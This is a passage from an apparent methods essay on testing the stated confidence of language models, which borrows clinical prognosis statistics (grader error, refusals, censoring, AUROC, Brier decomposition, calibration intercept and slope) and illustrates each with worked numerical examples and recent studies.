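| 95% | 95% | 86% | 9 points too high |
| 70% | 70% | 66% | 4 points too high |
| 50% | 50% | 50% | none |
| 30% | 30% | 34% | 4 points too low |

The grader's mistakes pull every observed frequency towards 50%, so the model's percentages look too extreme. Since models give most of their answers with high confidence, these mistakes would usually make them look more overconfident than they are.

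A lenient grader has the opposite effect. The invented model from the first section gave 1,000 answers with an average confidence of 85% and got 700 right. A grader that accepts all the right answers and a fifth of the wrong ones would mark 760 as right, so the model's overconfidence would appear to be 9 percentage points instead of 15.

If the tester knows the grader's error rates, they can solve the equation for *p*. In the table's first row, (0.86 − 0.1) / 0.8 gives the true 95%. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, correct accuracy scores this way. They estimate the error rates from human-labelled answers and widen the confidence interval to allow for the uncertainty in those estimates. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) reports simulations in which 90% intervals that ignored a substantial grader bias never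 contained the true value.

Using this correction for calibration requires the extra assumption that the grader is equally reliable at every confidence level. It may not be, because the questions a model is unsure about are probably also harder to grade, and a wrong answer that sounds certain could fool a grader more often. Testers also can't safely apply the grader's error rates on one model's answers to another model. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) shows that doing so can reverse a comparison between models while making the wrong result look certain. The safest approach is to have people grade a sample of each model's answers at each confidence level, without seeing the stated confidence.

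### Refusals and other missing replies

Doctors in PiPS2 gave no detailed survival estimate for 24 patients. Nine of the 24 (38%) died within a week, compared with 251 of all 1,833 patients (14%). The patients without estimates were therefore unusually sick, and dropping them would change the sample. Doctors predicted 37% of the deaths within a week, counting the nine without an estimate as missed. If they had predicted all nine, the figure would have been 41%.

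Language models fail to give usable replies for several reasons. In one of Kim and Kang's combinations, about 10% of the replies were unusable, largely because long answers hit the length limit before the model wrote its probability. Models also refuse some questions. In ConfidenceBench, most refusals were on questions about the exact wording of well-known texts, and most of those refusals were about copyright, which is unrelated to how sure the model was.

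ffrench-Constant and colleagues replaced every refusal or unreadable reply with a randomly chosen answer at 25% confidence. They wanted to avoid rewarding models that refuse the hardest questions. However, a random choice among four options is right 25% of the time, so on average the rule treats each refusal as a perfectly calibrated answer. Its expected Brier score is 0.1875, and five of the 15 models averaged worse than that, so they could have improved their scores by refusing everything.

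Michael and colleagues, whose age-at-death test is called LifeEval, removed replies they couldn't read. They also removed 54 replies with phrases like "maybe" or "I'm not sure", because they had not planned in advance how to score them. They then kept only the questions to which every model gave a usable answer. This makes the comparison between models fair, but a question is lost for all of them if even one model fails. Only 86 of 230 logic questions from a law school admission test remained. The logic questions were the hardest of their ordinary test questions, and the models were most overconfident on hard material, so if the discarded questions were harder than those kept, the published figures understate the overconfidence.

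A tester can calculate how much the missing replies could matter instead of choosing a rule for them. Suppose a model refuses 40 of 200 four-option questions and answers the other 160 with an average confidence of 80%, getting 120 right.

| Treatment of the 40 refusals | Average confidence | Accuracy | Overconfidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave them out | 80% | 75% | 5 points |
| Random answer at 25% | 69% | 65% | 4 points |
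| All wrong at 100% confidence | 84% | 60% | 24 points |
| All right at 0% confidence | 64% | 80% | −16 points |

The two ordinary treatments give nearly the same result, but the last two rows show that the data alone allow anything from 24 points of overconfidence to 16 points of underconfidence. These extremes are unrealistic, and a tester can narrow the range with a defensible assumption, such as a minimum confidence of 25%. Without such an assumption, the width of the range is always twice the share of missing replies, so with 4 refusals instead of 40 it would be only 4 points, and the choice of rule would hardly matter.

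### Censoring and forecasts that need a real wait

The researchers followed every PiPS2 patient for at least three months or until death. The probability questions covered at most 60 days, so the researchers learned the outcome of every one of those forecasts. They did not learn how long every patient lived, because some were still alive when observation ended. These patients' survival times are censored, meaning that the researchers know only that each patient lived at least that long. Leaving these patients out would remove the longest survivors and make the typical survival time look too short. The standard remedy is the Kaplan–Meier method, which counts each patient for as long as they are observed. It assumes that patients who are no longer observed have the same prospects as those who remain.

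Unlike quiz questions with an answer key, forecasts of future events and long agent tasks, such as rewriting a large program, involve waiting and censoring. Suppose agents make 100 attempts at such tasks, and when the tester stops the test after 24 hours, 50 have succeeded, 20 have failed and 30 are still running. Dropping the unfinished attempts gives a success rate of 71%, but the rate if all of them could finish might be anything from 50% to 80%. The Kaplan–Meier assumption is doubtful here, since attempts that take longer are probably the harder ones. It is simpler to define the event as success within 24 hours, which makes the rate exactly 50%, and to state that deadline when requesting the forecast. The model should also give its forecast before starting. A forecast requested at the tenth hour would reflect what the model had already learned about the task, and would be missing for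 any attempt that had crashed by then.

Scoring questions about future events before their deadline can bias the results. "Will this happen by 31 December?" can resolve to yes on any day but to no only at the end of the year. If a tester scores the resolved questions in October, all of them will be yes, and even a well-calibrated forecaster will seem to have given probabilities that were far too low. *ForecastBench* (2024), a benchmark that continually adds new questions, scores open prediction-market questions against the crowd's current forecast. This avoids the imbalance but uses the crowd's opinion in place of the outcome. A model that says 70% when the crowd also says 70% gets a squared error of 0 while the question is open. If 70% is the correct probability, the expected error once the question resolves is 0.7 × 0.3² + 0.3 × 0.7² = 0.21.

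### A live forecasting tournament

The closest current equivalent of a prospective study is FutureEval, a series of tournaments run by the forecasting platform Metaculus, in which people and AI systems forecast the same undecided events. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that a team of ten professional forecasters beat a team of the ten best bots by 0.26 points per question, a difference that chance could easily explain (p = 0.935). The professionals had led by 20 points in the second quarter of 2025 and by 1.25 in spring 2026. In summer 2026, four of the professionals still ranked above every individual bot.

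The spring round, which Metaculus described in detail, has several features of a good prognosis study. Both teams answered the same 99 questions, and the bots could not see the professionals' forecasts. The organisers chose the ten bots by their results on other questions, so a bot could not get into the team through luck on the 99. They also ranked individual entrants by total rather than average score, which discourages a bot from answering only a few questions. The 95% interval for the spring result ran from a lead of 4.9 points for the professionals to a lead of 2.4 for the bots, so the result is better described as too close to call than as a tie.

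ForecastBench supports the same conclusion with a weaker comparison. In July 2026, Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several AI systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters, people with an exceptional forecasting record. But the superforecasters had last made predictions in 2024. The institute's *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters* explains that they and the newest models had no questions in common, so the comparison depends on a statistical adjustment for question difficulty.

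### Outcomes in the training data

A model that was trained on a question and its answer is like a doctor who has read the death certificate before estimating survival. It may answer correctly with high confidence and appear well calibrated, but a user can learn little from those results about its calibration on new questions.

Live tests avoid this because, as Epoch AI notes, nobody yet knows the outcomes. The alternative is to use past events that the model cannot have read about. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know?* (2025) included only prediction-market questions that resolved after every tested model's training data ended. This left far fewer eligible questions, and some topics in its sample had only one to four questions.

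FABench also lets models search for information, so it has to keep later news out of the search results. Half of the results come from an archive of pages captured before 1 July 2026. The rest come from the live web, and another language model checks whether each page's text was public by that date. That model is not given the question or the outcome, so it cannot favour pages that match what happened. When Wang, Wang and Deng reviewed 3,087 pages a second time with more effort, they found 14 that disclosed later information but had passed the first review.

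Two results suggest that leaks had little effect. Without search, the best model scored 55 on a scale where a constant forecast of 50% scores 50 and perfect foresight scores 100, so the models seem to have learned little about the outcomes from training. The archive alone, which cannot contain later news, produced about four fifths of the improvement from search. With search, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 were almost equally accurate, but their expected calibration errors were 0.058 and 0.110 respectively. The benchmark will need new questions once developers train models on data from after July 2026.

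Other people's forecasts can also leak into an estimate. A bot that copies a prediction market's price may be well calibrated without making any estimate of its own. Wang, Wang and Deng block prediction-market sites for this reason, and in PiPS2 the doctors and nurses gave separate estimates before they discussed a patient.

### Repeated and related questions

Standard formulas for uncertainty assume that cases are independent, but cases rarely are. In PiPS2, each doctor assessed about four patients on average, and a doctor who is too hopeful about one patient may be too hopeful about the others. The clinicians were anonymous, so the researchers matched forms by the clinician's age, gender, seniority, profession and workplace to guess which ones came from the same person.

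For language models, the obvious clusters are repeated runs, such as the three in ConfidenceBench. If each question gets *m* replies with a correlation of *ρ*, then *n* replies in total carry as much information as *n* / (1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*) independent ones. With an assumed correlation of 0.8, ConfidenceBench's 600 replies per model carry as much information as about 231 independent replies. For a model with 70% accuracy, the margin of error is then about 6 percentage points, but it would be less than 4 if the replies were treated as independent. ffrench-Constant and colleagues report the variation between the three runs, which shows how much a score would change if the same questions were asked again. It doesn't show how much the score would change with 200 new questions, which is usually more important.

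Different questions can also be related, for example when several refer to the same passage. All of FABench's questions start from the same day, so one economic shock in July could have made many of its finance forecasts wrong together. A tester can allow for this by resampling whole groups of related questions rather than individual questions.

### Forecasts that change the outcome

When a doctor gives a patient in intensive care a 10% chance of survival and the team therefore withdraws life support, the patient's death seems to confirm the forecast, even if it was wrong. Acting on a model's confidence can distort a test of that confidence in a similar way. Suppose a model gives 100 answers with 40% confidence and 40 of them are right, which is perfect calibration. Because the confidence is low, a human reviewer checks all 100 and corrects 50 of the 60 mistakes. If the tester grades the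 corrected set, 90% of the answers are right and the model looks underconfident. In this case, the tester can avoid the problem simply by saving the answers before the review and grading those.

Forecasts are harder to test with agents because the tester cannot always separate an agent's first attempt from its reaction to the forecast. An agent that has just given itself a 30% chance of success may check its work more carefully, or it may give up early. The tester could ask for a forecast in a random half of the attempts and compare success rates with the other half. A difference would show that asking had changed the outcome.

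### What the medical checklists would add

Two checklists from 2025 cover much of this material. TRIPOD-LLM lists what authors should report when they study language models in health care. PROBAST+AI, an update of the 2019 tool PROBAST, helps reviewers judge the risk of bias in medical prediction models. The items in this table would carry over with little change.

| Checklist item | Use in a test of stated confidence |
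|---|---|
| Model version, end of training and dates of the data (TRIPOD-LLM) | Show that the outcomes became public after training |
| Prompts and generation settings (TRIPOD-LLM) | Print the exact request for confidence, its timing and any length limit |
| Number of human labellers and their agreement (TRIPOD-LLM) | Report the automated grader's error rates against human graders |
| Outcome judged without knowledge of the predictors (PROBAST) | Hide the stated confidence from the grader |
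| All enrolled participants in the analysis (PROBAST) | Count refusals and unreadable replies, and give bounds |
| Appropriate handling of censoring (PROBAST) | State how open questions and unfinished tasks were scored |

Questions about how developers selected a statistical model's variables don't directly apply, because the tester usually isn't building a model. Tuning prompts is an exception. A tester who tries ten prompts and reports the one with the best calibration on the same questions has made the same mistake as a statistician who validates a model on the same patients used to fit it. TRIPOD-LLM covers this by requiring authors to describe the data they used to develop their prompts.

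Kim and Kang offer their own checklist for comparing stated and token confidence. It is more specific than the medical checklists about prompts, the rule for marking answers right, and the calculation of calibration error. It has no item on missing replies, though they dropped every reply they could not read.

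## Whether higher confidence goes with right answers

Discrimination is how well stated confidence ranks right answers above wrong ones. The usual measure is the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with a tie counting as half. Clinical researchers use the same measure, often called the c-statistic, to compare patients who had an event with patients who did not (Van Calster, Collins and colleagues, 2024, *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions*).

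The invented model from the first section gave 700 right and 300 wrong answers, which makes 700 × 300 = 210,000 pairs.

| Confidence in the right answer | Confidence in the wrong answer | Pairs | Credit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 70% | 480 × 180 = 86,400 | 86,400 |
| 95% | 95% | 480 × 120 = 57,600 | 28,800 |
| 70% | 70% | 220 × 180 = 39,600 | 19,800 |
| 70% | 95% | 220 × 120 = 26,400 | 0 |
| All pairs | | 210,000 | 135,000 |

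The AUROC is 135,000 / 210,000, or 0.643, where 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. In *The Metacognitive Profile Atlas* (2026), Cacioli gave 33 real models up to 1,500 multiple-choice exam questions each and asked for a confidence from 0 to 100. Their AUROCs ranged from 0.498 for the small Gemma 3 1B to 0.806 for Claude Opus 4.6.

If every confidence in the example were divided by ten, the model would give 9.5% and 7% instead of 95% and 70%. The answers would stay in the same order, so the AUROC would still be 0.643, even though the percentages would be far too low. The AUROC therefore can't show whether the percentages match how often the answers are right. Van Calster and colleagues make the same point with a model that estimates the risk that an ovarian tumour is malignant. Its AUROC was 0.91 among 894 women, yet 23% more of the tumours were malignant than it had predicted.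 The doctors whose predictions Glare and colleagues reviewed also ranked patients well, although they overestimated how long patients would survive.

### Ties and confidence stuck near the top

Ties make up 46% of the pairs in the example, so the score depends heavily on how they are counted. *The Area Under the ROC Curve as a Measure of Clustering Quality* (2020) describes two less common rules, an optimistic one that gives ties full credit and a pessimistic one that gives them none. The example would score 0.874 under the first and 0.411 under the second. Half credit is the sensible choice because it matches the average result of breaking ties by coin toss, and a model that states the same confidence for every answer then scores exactly 0.5.

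Some models state high confidence in nearly all their answers. In a preregistered study from April 2026, *Verbal Confidence Saturation in 3–9B Open-Weight Instruction-Tuned LLMs*, Cacioli asked seven small models 524 trivia questions and told them to give their confidence as a percentage after each answer. On average, 91.7% of the percentages were 95 or higher, though the models answered only about 59 to 76% of the questions correctly. Two models never gave a percentage below 50. The AUROCs ranged from 0.527 to 0.683, and for most of the models they depended largely on the few answers with lower confidence.

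Cacioli's conclusion that a system can't act on a signal that is identical for 97% of inputs seems slightly too strong. Suppose a model gives 1,000 answers, of which 700 are right, and states 95% confidence for all but 80 of them. If those 80 have lower stated confidence and are all wrong, the AUROC is only 0.633, but a user who discards them avoids 80 errors without losing any right answers. However, the other 220 errors have the same stated confidence as the right answers, so rescaling the numbers can't separate them.

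The models may still have information that their percentages do not convey. In the trivia study, the seven models' average confidence in a question had a correlation of 0.50 with its difficulty. Ghosh, Kumar and Garg (2026), in *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models*, found something similar with five models from the Qwen2.5 family. The models stated 90% or more in 13,121 of 15,000 replies. But when the researchers offered one point for a right answer, minus two for a wrong one and zero for passing, the models passed on 26.8% of those same questions. Passing makes sense only if the chance of being right is below two thirds. (The small models may simply have followed the scoring rule badly, so this is weak evidence of hidden doubt.)

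Testers can also create ties by accident. In the first version of the atlas, the analysis software inserted a confidence of 50 wherever it could not find a number, which happened for 980 of GPT-oss-120B's 1,500 answers. The model's AUROC was 0.530 with the inserted values included and 0.800 on its 518 usable replies.

### When ties change which method wins

When a model uses only a few distinct confidence values, testers also have trouble measuring how much accuracy improves as it withholds its least confident answers. Merdjanovska, Zaidan and Rücklé (2026) studied this with Qwen3-32B in *Evaluation Pitfalls and Sparsity Limitations in LLM-based Confidence Estimates for Classification*. When labelling a set of texts as positive or negative, the model used only eight different confidence values and gave exactly 95% for more than half of the texts. Withholding 23.6% of its answers left an accuracy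 of 97.9%. The next available cut-off withheld 39.7% and left 98.7%, so testers could not measure accuracy for any share in between.

Researchers plot accuracy against the share of answers withheld and use the area under the curve as a score. Between two cut-offs, they can draw a straight line, as if accuracy improved gradually, or hold accuracy constant until the next cut-off, which produces steps. The table gives the average scores over four datasets, with each method's rank in brackets.

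| Source of the confidence | Straight lines | Steps |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement among four sampled answers | 0.808 (1) | 0.683 (5) |
| One stated percentage | 0.758 (2) | 0.713 (4) |
| Percentages for the two likeliest labels | 0.757 (3) | 0.731 (2) |
| Average of several stated percentages | 0.741 (4) | 0.734 (1) |
| Model's internal probability for the label | 0.723 (5) | 0.723 (3) |

The straight lines are misleading because they score the invented model, whose confidence carries some information, below a model whose confidence carries none. By convention, the curve ends at 100% accuracy when the model withholds every answer. A model with 70% accuracy that always states the same confidence has only one real point on the curve, and a straight line from 70% to 100% gives it a score of 0.85. The invented model gets 0.84. With steps, the constant-confidence model gets 0.70 and the invented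 model gets 0.76, which is the right order. Straight lines inflate the scores of models that state few distinct confidence values, so Merdjanovska and colleagues are right to recommend steps for this curve.

The AUROC is different, although they describe steps as its default too. Its curve plots the share of right answers above each confidence threshold against the share of wrong answers above it. Joining the points with straight lines is equivalent to giving ties half credit, while steps can produce the pessimistic figure of 0.411. A paper that reports either area should therefore specify how it joined the points.

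Merdjanovska and colleagues also tried to break the ties by weighting each digit of the stated percentage by the probability the model assigned to it. This increased the number of distinct values from 8 to 630 on the same set. A user who wanted at least 98% accuracy could then withhold 28.1% of the answers instead of 39.7%. But across the four datasets the AUROC rose only from 0.661 to 0.670. Finer values give more choice of cut-off, but they improve the ranking only if right answers tend to score higher than wrong ones that they were previously tied with.

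### Splitting the Brier score

The Brier score, or mean squared error, reflects both calibration and discrimination. In 1973 Allan Murphy, who worked on weather forecasting, showed how to split it into parts:

Brier score = reliability − resolution + uncertainty

The calculation of the parts starts by grouping the answers by stated confidence. Reliability is the average squared gap between a group's confidence and its share of right answers, so lower is better, despite the name. Resolution is the average squared gap between each group's share of right answers and the overall share, and higher is better. Uncertainty is the overall share right multiplied by the overall share wrong, so it doesn't depend on the stated confidence.

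In the running example, both groups' confidence is 15 points too high, so reliability is 0.15² = 0.0225. The groups are right 80% and 55% of the time, against 70% overall, so resolution is 0.6 × 0.10² + 0.4 × 0.15² = 0.015. Uncertainty is 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21. The Brier score is 0.0225 − 0.015 + 0.21 = 0.2175. Dividing every confidence by ten raises reliability to 0.390 but leaves resolution unchanged. Unlike the AUROC, resolution doesn't depend on which group has the higher confidence. If the model swapped its two confidence levels, resolution would still be 0.015, but the AUROC would fall to 0.357.

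Ghosh and colleagues used this split to compare three signals. The verbal signal was the model's choice among five phrases, from "certain" to "no idea", converted to probabilities. The internal signal came from a simple classifier that read the model's internal state before the model answered, and the behavioural signal was the agreement among ten sampled answers. After they recalibrated each signal separately for every combination of model and question set, the expected calibration errors were almost equal, at 0.036 for verbal, 0.037 for internal and 0.043 for behavioural confidence, and chance could explain the differences.

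Those three figures cover partly different questions. For 842 questions, all three signals were available.

| Signal | Expected calibration error | Reliability | Resolution | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verbal | 0.037 | 0.002 | 0.032 | 0.171 |
| Internal | 0.050 | 0.002 | 0.052 | 0.152 |
| Behavioural | 0.070 | 0.008 | 0.064 | 0.147 |

On these matched questions, behavioural confidence was clearly worse calibrated, but it had 2.02 times the resolution of verbal confidence and the best Brier score. The models got 28% of the questions right, so the uncertainty term of the Brier score was about 0.202, which is the resolution a perfect signal would have. Verbal confidence reached about 16% of that maximum and behavioural confidence about 31%. Choosing a signal by calibration error alone would have meant choosing the least informative one.

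The verbal signal's calibration error is low largely because recalibration moved most of its values close to the average success rate. Recalibration also gives every signal some resolution. If a signal contained no information about individual questions, recalibrating it would assign each question the success rate of its set, which alone separates easy sets from hard ones. Because all three signals get this benefit, the advantage of behavioural confidence within a single set may well be larger than twofold. However, behavioural confidence requires ten answers per question, and the models were small, with at most 7 billion parameters.

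The same trade-off can occur between two ways of obtaining stated confidence. In *Just how sure are you?*, Senoglu, Toschi and colleagues (2026) trained a small medical model to state its confidence in answers about medical images. On one set of questions, its calibration error was 0.184 and its AUROC was 0.926. A method that combined replies to several prompts had a much lower calibration error, 0.050, but an AUROC of only 0.693, because its confidence values clustered near the average accuracy. The trained model also answered more questions correctly (80.5% against 69.6%), so the comparison isn't purely about confidence. The trained model is still probably the better starting point for a tester who has graded answers to recalibrate with, because recalibration can correct the percentages but, as Van Calster and colleagues note, cannot improve the ranking.

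### The effect of the question mix

Separating easy sets of questions from hard ones can raise a signal's AUROC, just as it can raise its resolution. Suppose a tester adds 1,000 trivial and 1,000 impossible questions to the 1,000 in the running example. The model gets every trivial question right at 99% confidence and every impossible one wrong at 50%. With 1,700 right answers and 1,300 wrong ones, the AUROC rises from 0.643 to 0.966, although the model is no better at ranking its answers to the original questions. Any model that can tell the trivial questions from the impossible ones would get a high AUROC on this test.

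*Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* (Esfandyaridoulabi, Arkoh and colleagues, 2026) gives a real example from software agents, though for predictors of failure rather than stated confidence. An agent attempted two programming tasks ten times each and solved one nine times and the other once. A predictor that uses only these success rates has an AUROC of 0.900 over the 20 attempts. Within either task, its AUROC is exactly 0.5, because it gives every attempt at that task the same score.

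Bulut (2026), in *It's the Problem, Not the Path*, writes this as a weighted average:

AUROC over all pairs = *λ* × AUROC within questions + (1 − *λ*) × AUROC between questions

*λ* is the share of pairs in which both answers are to the same question. It is 18% in the two-task example but tiny in large tests. More than 99.93% of the pairs that Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues examined involved different tasks or different agents. Bulut reconstructed a published method that predicts success from a model's internal signals after only four tokens. The reconstruction scored 0.849 overall but 0.496 within problems. *Certainty Is Not Just Correctness* (2026) reports a smaller drop for a measure based on token probabilities, from 0.799 overall to 0.583 within questions.

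Recognising hard questions is still useful to someone who asks a model many different questions and wants to know which answers to check. For that purpose, it hardly matters whether low confidence comes from the difficulty of the question or from an error in the answer. The difference matters when choosing between several answers to one question or deciding whether to stop an agent halfway through a task. Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues estimate that early stopping is worthwhile only when the AUROC within tasks reaches about 0.84 to 0.93, but the early predictors they tested reached 0.50 to 0.55.

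Prognosis researchers call this effect case mix. *External validation of clinical prediction models using big datasets from e-health records* describes a coronary heart disease model whose c-statistic rose by about 0.05 for every five-year increase in the standard deviation of patients' ages. A wider range of ages makes it easier to pick out high-risk patients, just as a wider range of question difficulty makes it easier to pick out wrong answers. A drop in the c-statistic at a new hospital may therefore reflect more similar patients rather than a worse model. According to *Assessing Discriminative Performance at External Validation of Clinical Prediction Models*, no single summary test can separate the two explanations.

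For language models, an AUROC from one benchmark is not comparable with an AUROC from another. Pooling the parts of one benchmark can also mislead. Ghinassi, La and Ong (2026), in *Estimating Uncertainty of Omnimodal Large Language Models via External Omnimodal Embeddings*, tested confidence measures on four sets of questions with accuracies from about 40% to over 80%. One measure had a higher AUROC than another when they pooled the sets (0.637 against 0.612), but a lower one when they averaged the four separate AUROCs (0.602 against 0.610). These gaps are small, so the reversal illustrates the risk of pooling more than it shows which measure is better. Averaging removes the effect of differences between the sets, but each set can still mix easy and hard questions.

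Confidence can be no better than chance at separating right answers from wrong ones on one subject, even when the overall figure is higher. In Cacioli's atlas, Gemini 2.5 Pro had an AUROC of 0.712 overall, 0.889 on applied and professional subjects, and 0.485 on natural science. This was the most extreme case among the 33 models, and most of the atlas's profiles by subject were too unstable to interpret, but sampling error is unlikely to explain a gap that large. Difficulty alone does not explain the pattern across models, since confidence best separated right answers from wrong ones on applied subjects, where average accuracy was lowest.

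### Comparing models that make different mistakes

Two models make different mistakes even on the same questions, so a newer model can achieve a higher AUROC either by avoiding the older model's most confident errors or by stating lower confidence in the errors that remain. To separate these explanations, Cacioli looked at questions that an older model had answered wrongly with at least 70% confidence.

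The AUROC rose from 0.565 for Gemma 3 27B to 0.771 for Gemma 4 31B. Gemma 4 correctly answered 82.6% of the questions that Gemma 3 had confidently got wrong, but its confidence in the remaining errors was hardly lower. On 32 questions that only Gemma 4 got wrong, its average confidence was 90.8%. The AUROC also rose from 0.708 for Claude Opus 4.1 to 0.798 for Opus 4.5. Opus 4.5 corrected only 35% of Opus 4.1's confident errors, but average confidence in the rest fell from 89.1% to 81.2%. Almost any successor would look somewhat more cautious on questions selected because the older model was too confident. However, the same selection showed no such fall between Opus 4.5 and 4.7, so the improvement in Opus 4.5 was probably real.

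Both kinds of progress help users, but only the second makes low confidence a better warning. As models become more accurate, the AUROC also depends on fewer errors. Van Calster and colleagues cite an early rule of thumb that a validation study needs at least 100 to 200 cases in its smaller outcome group, which for an accurate model is the wrong answers. The most accurate model in ConfidenceBench had only about 35.

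### Plotting right and wrong answers separately

Van Calster and colleagues list a plot of the predicted probabilities for each outcome group as essential, along with the AUROC, a calibration plot and a measure of usefulness for decisions. For a language model, the plot by outcome group shows one distribution of confidence for right answers and another for wrong ones. The table gives the numbers for this plot for the running example and for the invented model that stated 95% for all but 80 of its answers. The table uses 70% as the stated confidence for those 80.

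| Stated confidence | Running example: right | Running example: wrong | Mostly 95%: right | Mostly 95%: wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 69% | 40% | 100% | 73% |
| 70% | 31% | 60% | 0% | 27% |

The two models have almost the same AUROC, 0.643 and 0.633, but their answers need to be checked differently. In the running example, checking every answer given at 70% confidence would catch 60% of the errors, but it would also mean checking 220 right answers. The other model's 70% answers are all wrong, but 73% of its errors are given at 95% confidence, so checking only the 70% answers would miss them.

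A bar chart with one bar for each value the model used suits these distributions when the model uses only a few round numbers, because it shows the ties directly. Clinical papers often use smooth shapes called violin plots, but these smooth over the gaps between values. *Methodological guidance for the evaluation and updating of clinical prediction models* mentions boxplots, but if more than three quarters of both the right and the wrong answers have the same top value, a boxplot shrinks both boxes to the same line.

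Drawing the bars separately for each topic or level of difficulty also shows the effect of the question mix. In the test with 3,000 questions, the trivial ones would appear as right answers at 99% and the impossible ones as wrong answers at 50%. For the original questions, right and wrong answers would still overlap at 70% and 95%.

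## Whether stated percentages match success rates

A model's AUROC stays the same if all its percentages are divided by ten, so testers have to check separately whether the percentages are right. In medicine, wrong percentages can matter more than small differences in ranking. *Calibration* (Van Calster, McLernon and colleagues, 2019) compares two models that estimate the ten-year risk of cardiovascular disease. Among 2 million British patients, QRISK2-2011 had an AUROC of 0.771 and NICE Framingham had 0.776, but Framingham overestimated the risk. At the traditional threshold of 20%, Framingham would select 206 of every 1,000 men aged 35 to 74 for treatment, compared with 110 for QRISK2.

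### Four levels of calibration

Clinical statisticians distinguish four levels of calibration. As *Recalibration Methods for Improved Clinical Utility of Risk Scores* explains, a model that meets one level also meets all the levels below it.

| Level | Requirement | Test | Errors that can remain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | Average confidence equals accuracy | O:E ratio or calibration intercept | Overconfidence in some answers offsets underconfidence in others |
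| Weak | Confidence is also neither too extreme nor too moderate overall | Calibration slope, together with the intercept | Errors at particular percentages offset each other |
| Moderate | At every stated percentage, that share of answers is right | Calibration plot | Percentages are wrong for particular kinds of question |
| Strong | The same holds for every combination of question features | No complete test | None |

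The averages in PiPS2 matched closely, but this showed only mean calibration. Scale Labs, which runs a leaderboard for the benchmark Humanity's Last Exam, likewise calls a model well calibrated if its average confidence is similar to its accuracy.

Weak calibration also rules out overconfidence in a model's more confident answers that offsets underconfidence in the rest, but it can miss other errors. This invented model passes both tests for weak calibration.

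| Stated confidence | Answers | Right | Share right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 250 | 245 | 98% |
| 75% | 500 | 335 | 67% |
| 50% | 250 | 145 | 58% |

Every stated percentage differs from the actual success rate by 8 points, even though the percentages imply the correct total of 725 right answers and the calibration slope is exactly 1. A calibration plot would show these errors immediately.

Moderate calibration is what most people mean by "well calibrated". However, among the answers to which it gives 80%, a moderately calibrated model could be right on 95% of those about history and 65% of those about chemistry. Strong calibration rules out all such differences, but Van Calster, McLernon and colleagues call it a utopic goal. Testers can still draw separate calibration plots for a few important groups of questions.

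### Percentages that are too high or too extreme

Suppose a model states confidence *c* for each answer, and *z* is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. The O:E ratio is then

O:E = sum of *z* / sum of *c*

The running example has 600 answers at 95% and 400 at 70%, so the model predicts 570 + 280 = 850 right answers. It gives 700, and the O:E ratio is 700 / 850 = 0.82. The same data give a ratio of 2.0 if the tester counts errors, because the model predicts 150 and makes 300. A paper that reports an O:E ratio therefore has to specify whether it counted right answers or errors.

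The calibration intercept and slope use log-odds, ln(*c* / (1 − *c*)). A confidence of 95% means odds of 19 to 1 and log-odds of 2.94, while 70% means odds of 7 to 3 and log-odds of 0.85. To find the intercept *a*, the tester fits

log-odds of a right answer = *a* + log-odds of *c*

Fitting the intercept *a* makes the adjusted percentages, averaged over all answers, equal the actual share of right answers, which is 70% in the example. The fitted *a* is about −1.06, which divides all the odds by 2.9 and turns 95% into 87% and 70% into 45%. A negative intercept means that the stated percentages are too high on average. The true shares are 80% and 55%, so the adjusted percentages are too far apart.

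The calibration slope *b* measures this remaining fault:

log-odds of a right answer = *a*′ + *b* × log-odds of *c*

The log-odds of the true shares are 1.39 and 0.20, so *b* = (1.39 − 0.20) / (2.94 − 0.85), or about 0.57. A slope below 1 means that the percentages are too extreme. (The constant *a*′ in this equation is −0.28. It is not the calibration intercept, for which the slope is fixed at 1.)

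The percentages are too extreme, even though both are 15 points too high, because a 15-point gap matters more near 100%. The model's error rate is four times what its stated confidence implies at 95% (20% instead of 5%), but only one and a half times at 70% (45% instead of 30%).

In everyday use, "overconfident" covers both faults. *Perioperative risk scores* illustrates excessive extremeness with a model that predicts a risk near 100% for patients whose actual risk is 75%, and near 0% for patients whose actual risk is 25%, though its average prediction could be perfect. The ovarian tumour model that Van Calster and colleagues examined has an intercept of 0.81 and a slope of 0.93, so its risks are too low but about as spread out as they should be. A heart disease model in the 2019 paper has both faults, with an intercept of −1.04 and a slope of 0.63 among 4,888 patients in Innsbruck. These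 values are close to those in the running example.

Language models rarely state confidence below 50%, which makes it harder to tell whether their percentages are too high overall or too extreme. If all the percentages are above 50%, making them less extreme also lowers them. Testers can distinguish the two faults better if the test includes questions for which the model gives low percentages.

The slope can't be calculated with a stated confidence of 100%, because its log-odds are infinite. Testers usually replace it with a slightly lower number, but the choice of number affects the slope. If the model in the running example had stated 100% instead of 95%, the slope would be 0.32 with a replacement value of 99% and 0.20 with 99.9%. Testers should therefore report the value they used, or rely on the O:E ratio and the calibration plot, which don't need log-odds.

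### Calibration plots and smoothed curves

A calibration plot shows stated confidence on the horizontal axis and the share of right answers on the vertical axis. If calibration is perfect, every point lies on the diagonal. In the running example, 80% of the answers given with 95% confidence are right, as are 55% of those given with 70% confidence, so both points fall below the diagonal.

Clinical researchers usually divide patients into five or ten equal groups by predicted risk and plot one point per group. Van Calster and colleagues point out that the plot's appearance depends on the grouping and that one group can contain very different predictions. Equal groups are also impossible when a language model gives most of its answers the same percentage. Plotting one point for each percentage the model used, each with a confidence interval and the number of answers, is simpler.

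When predictions take many different values, researchers can draw a smooth curve through the individual outcomes instead. The integrated calibration index (ICI) summarises its distance from the diagonal:

ICI = average of |*s*(*c*) − *c*|

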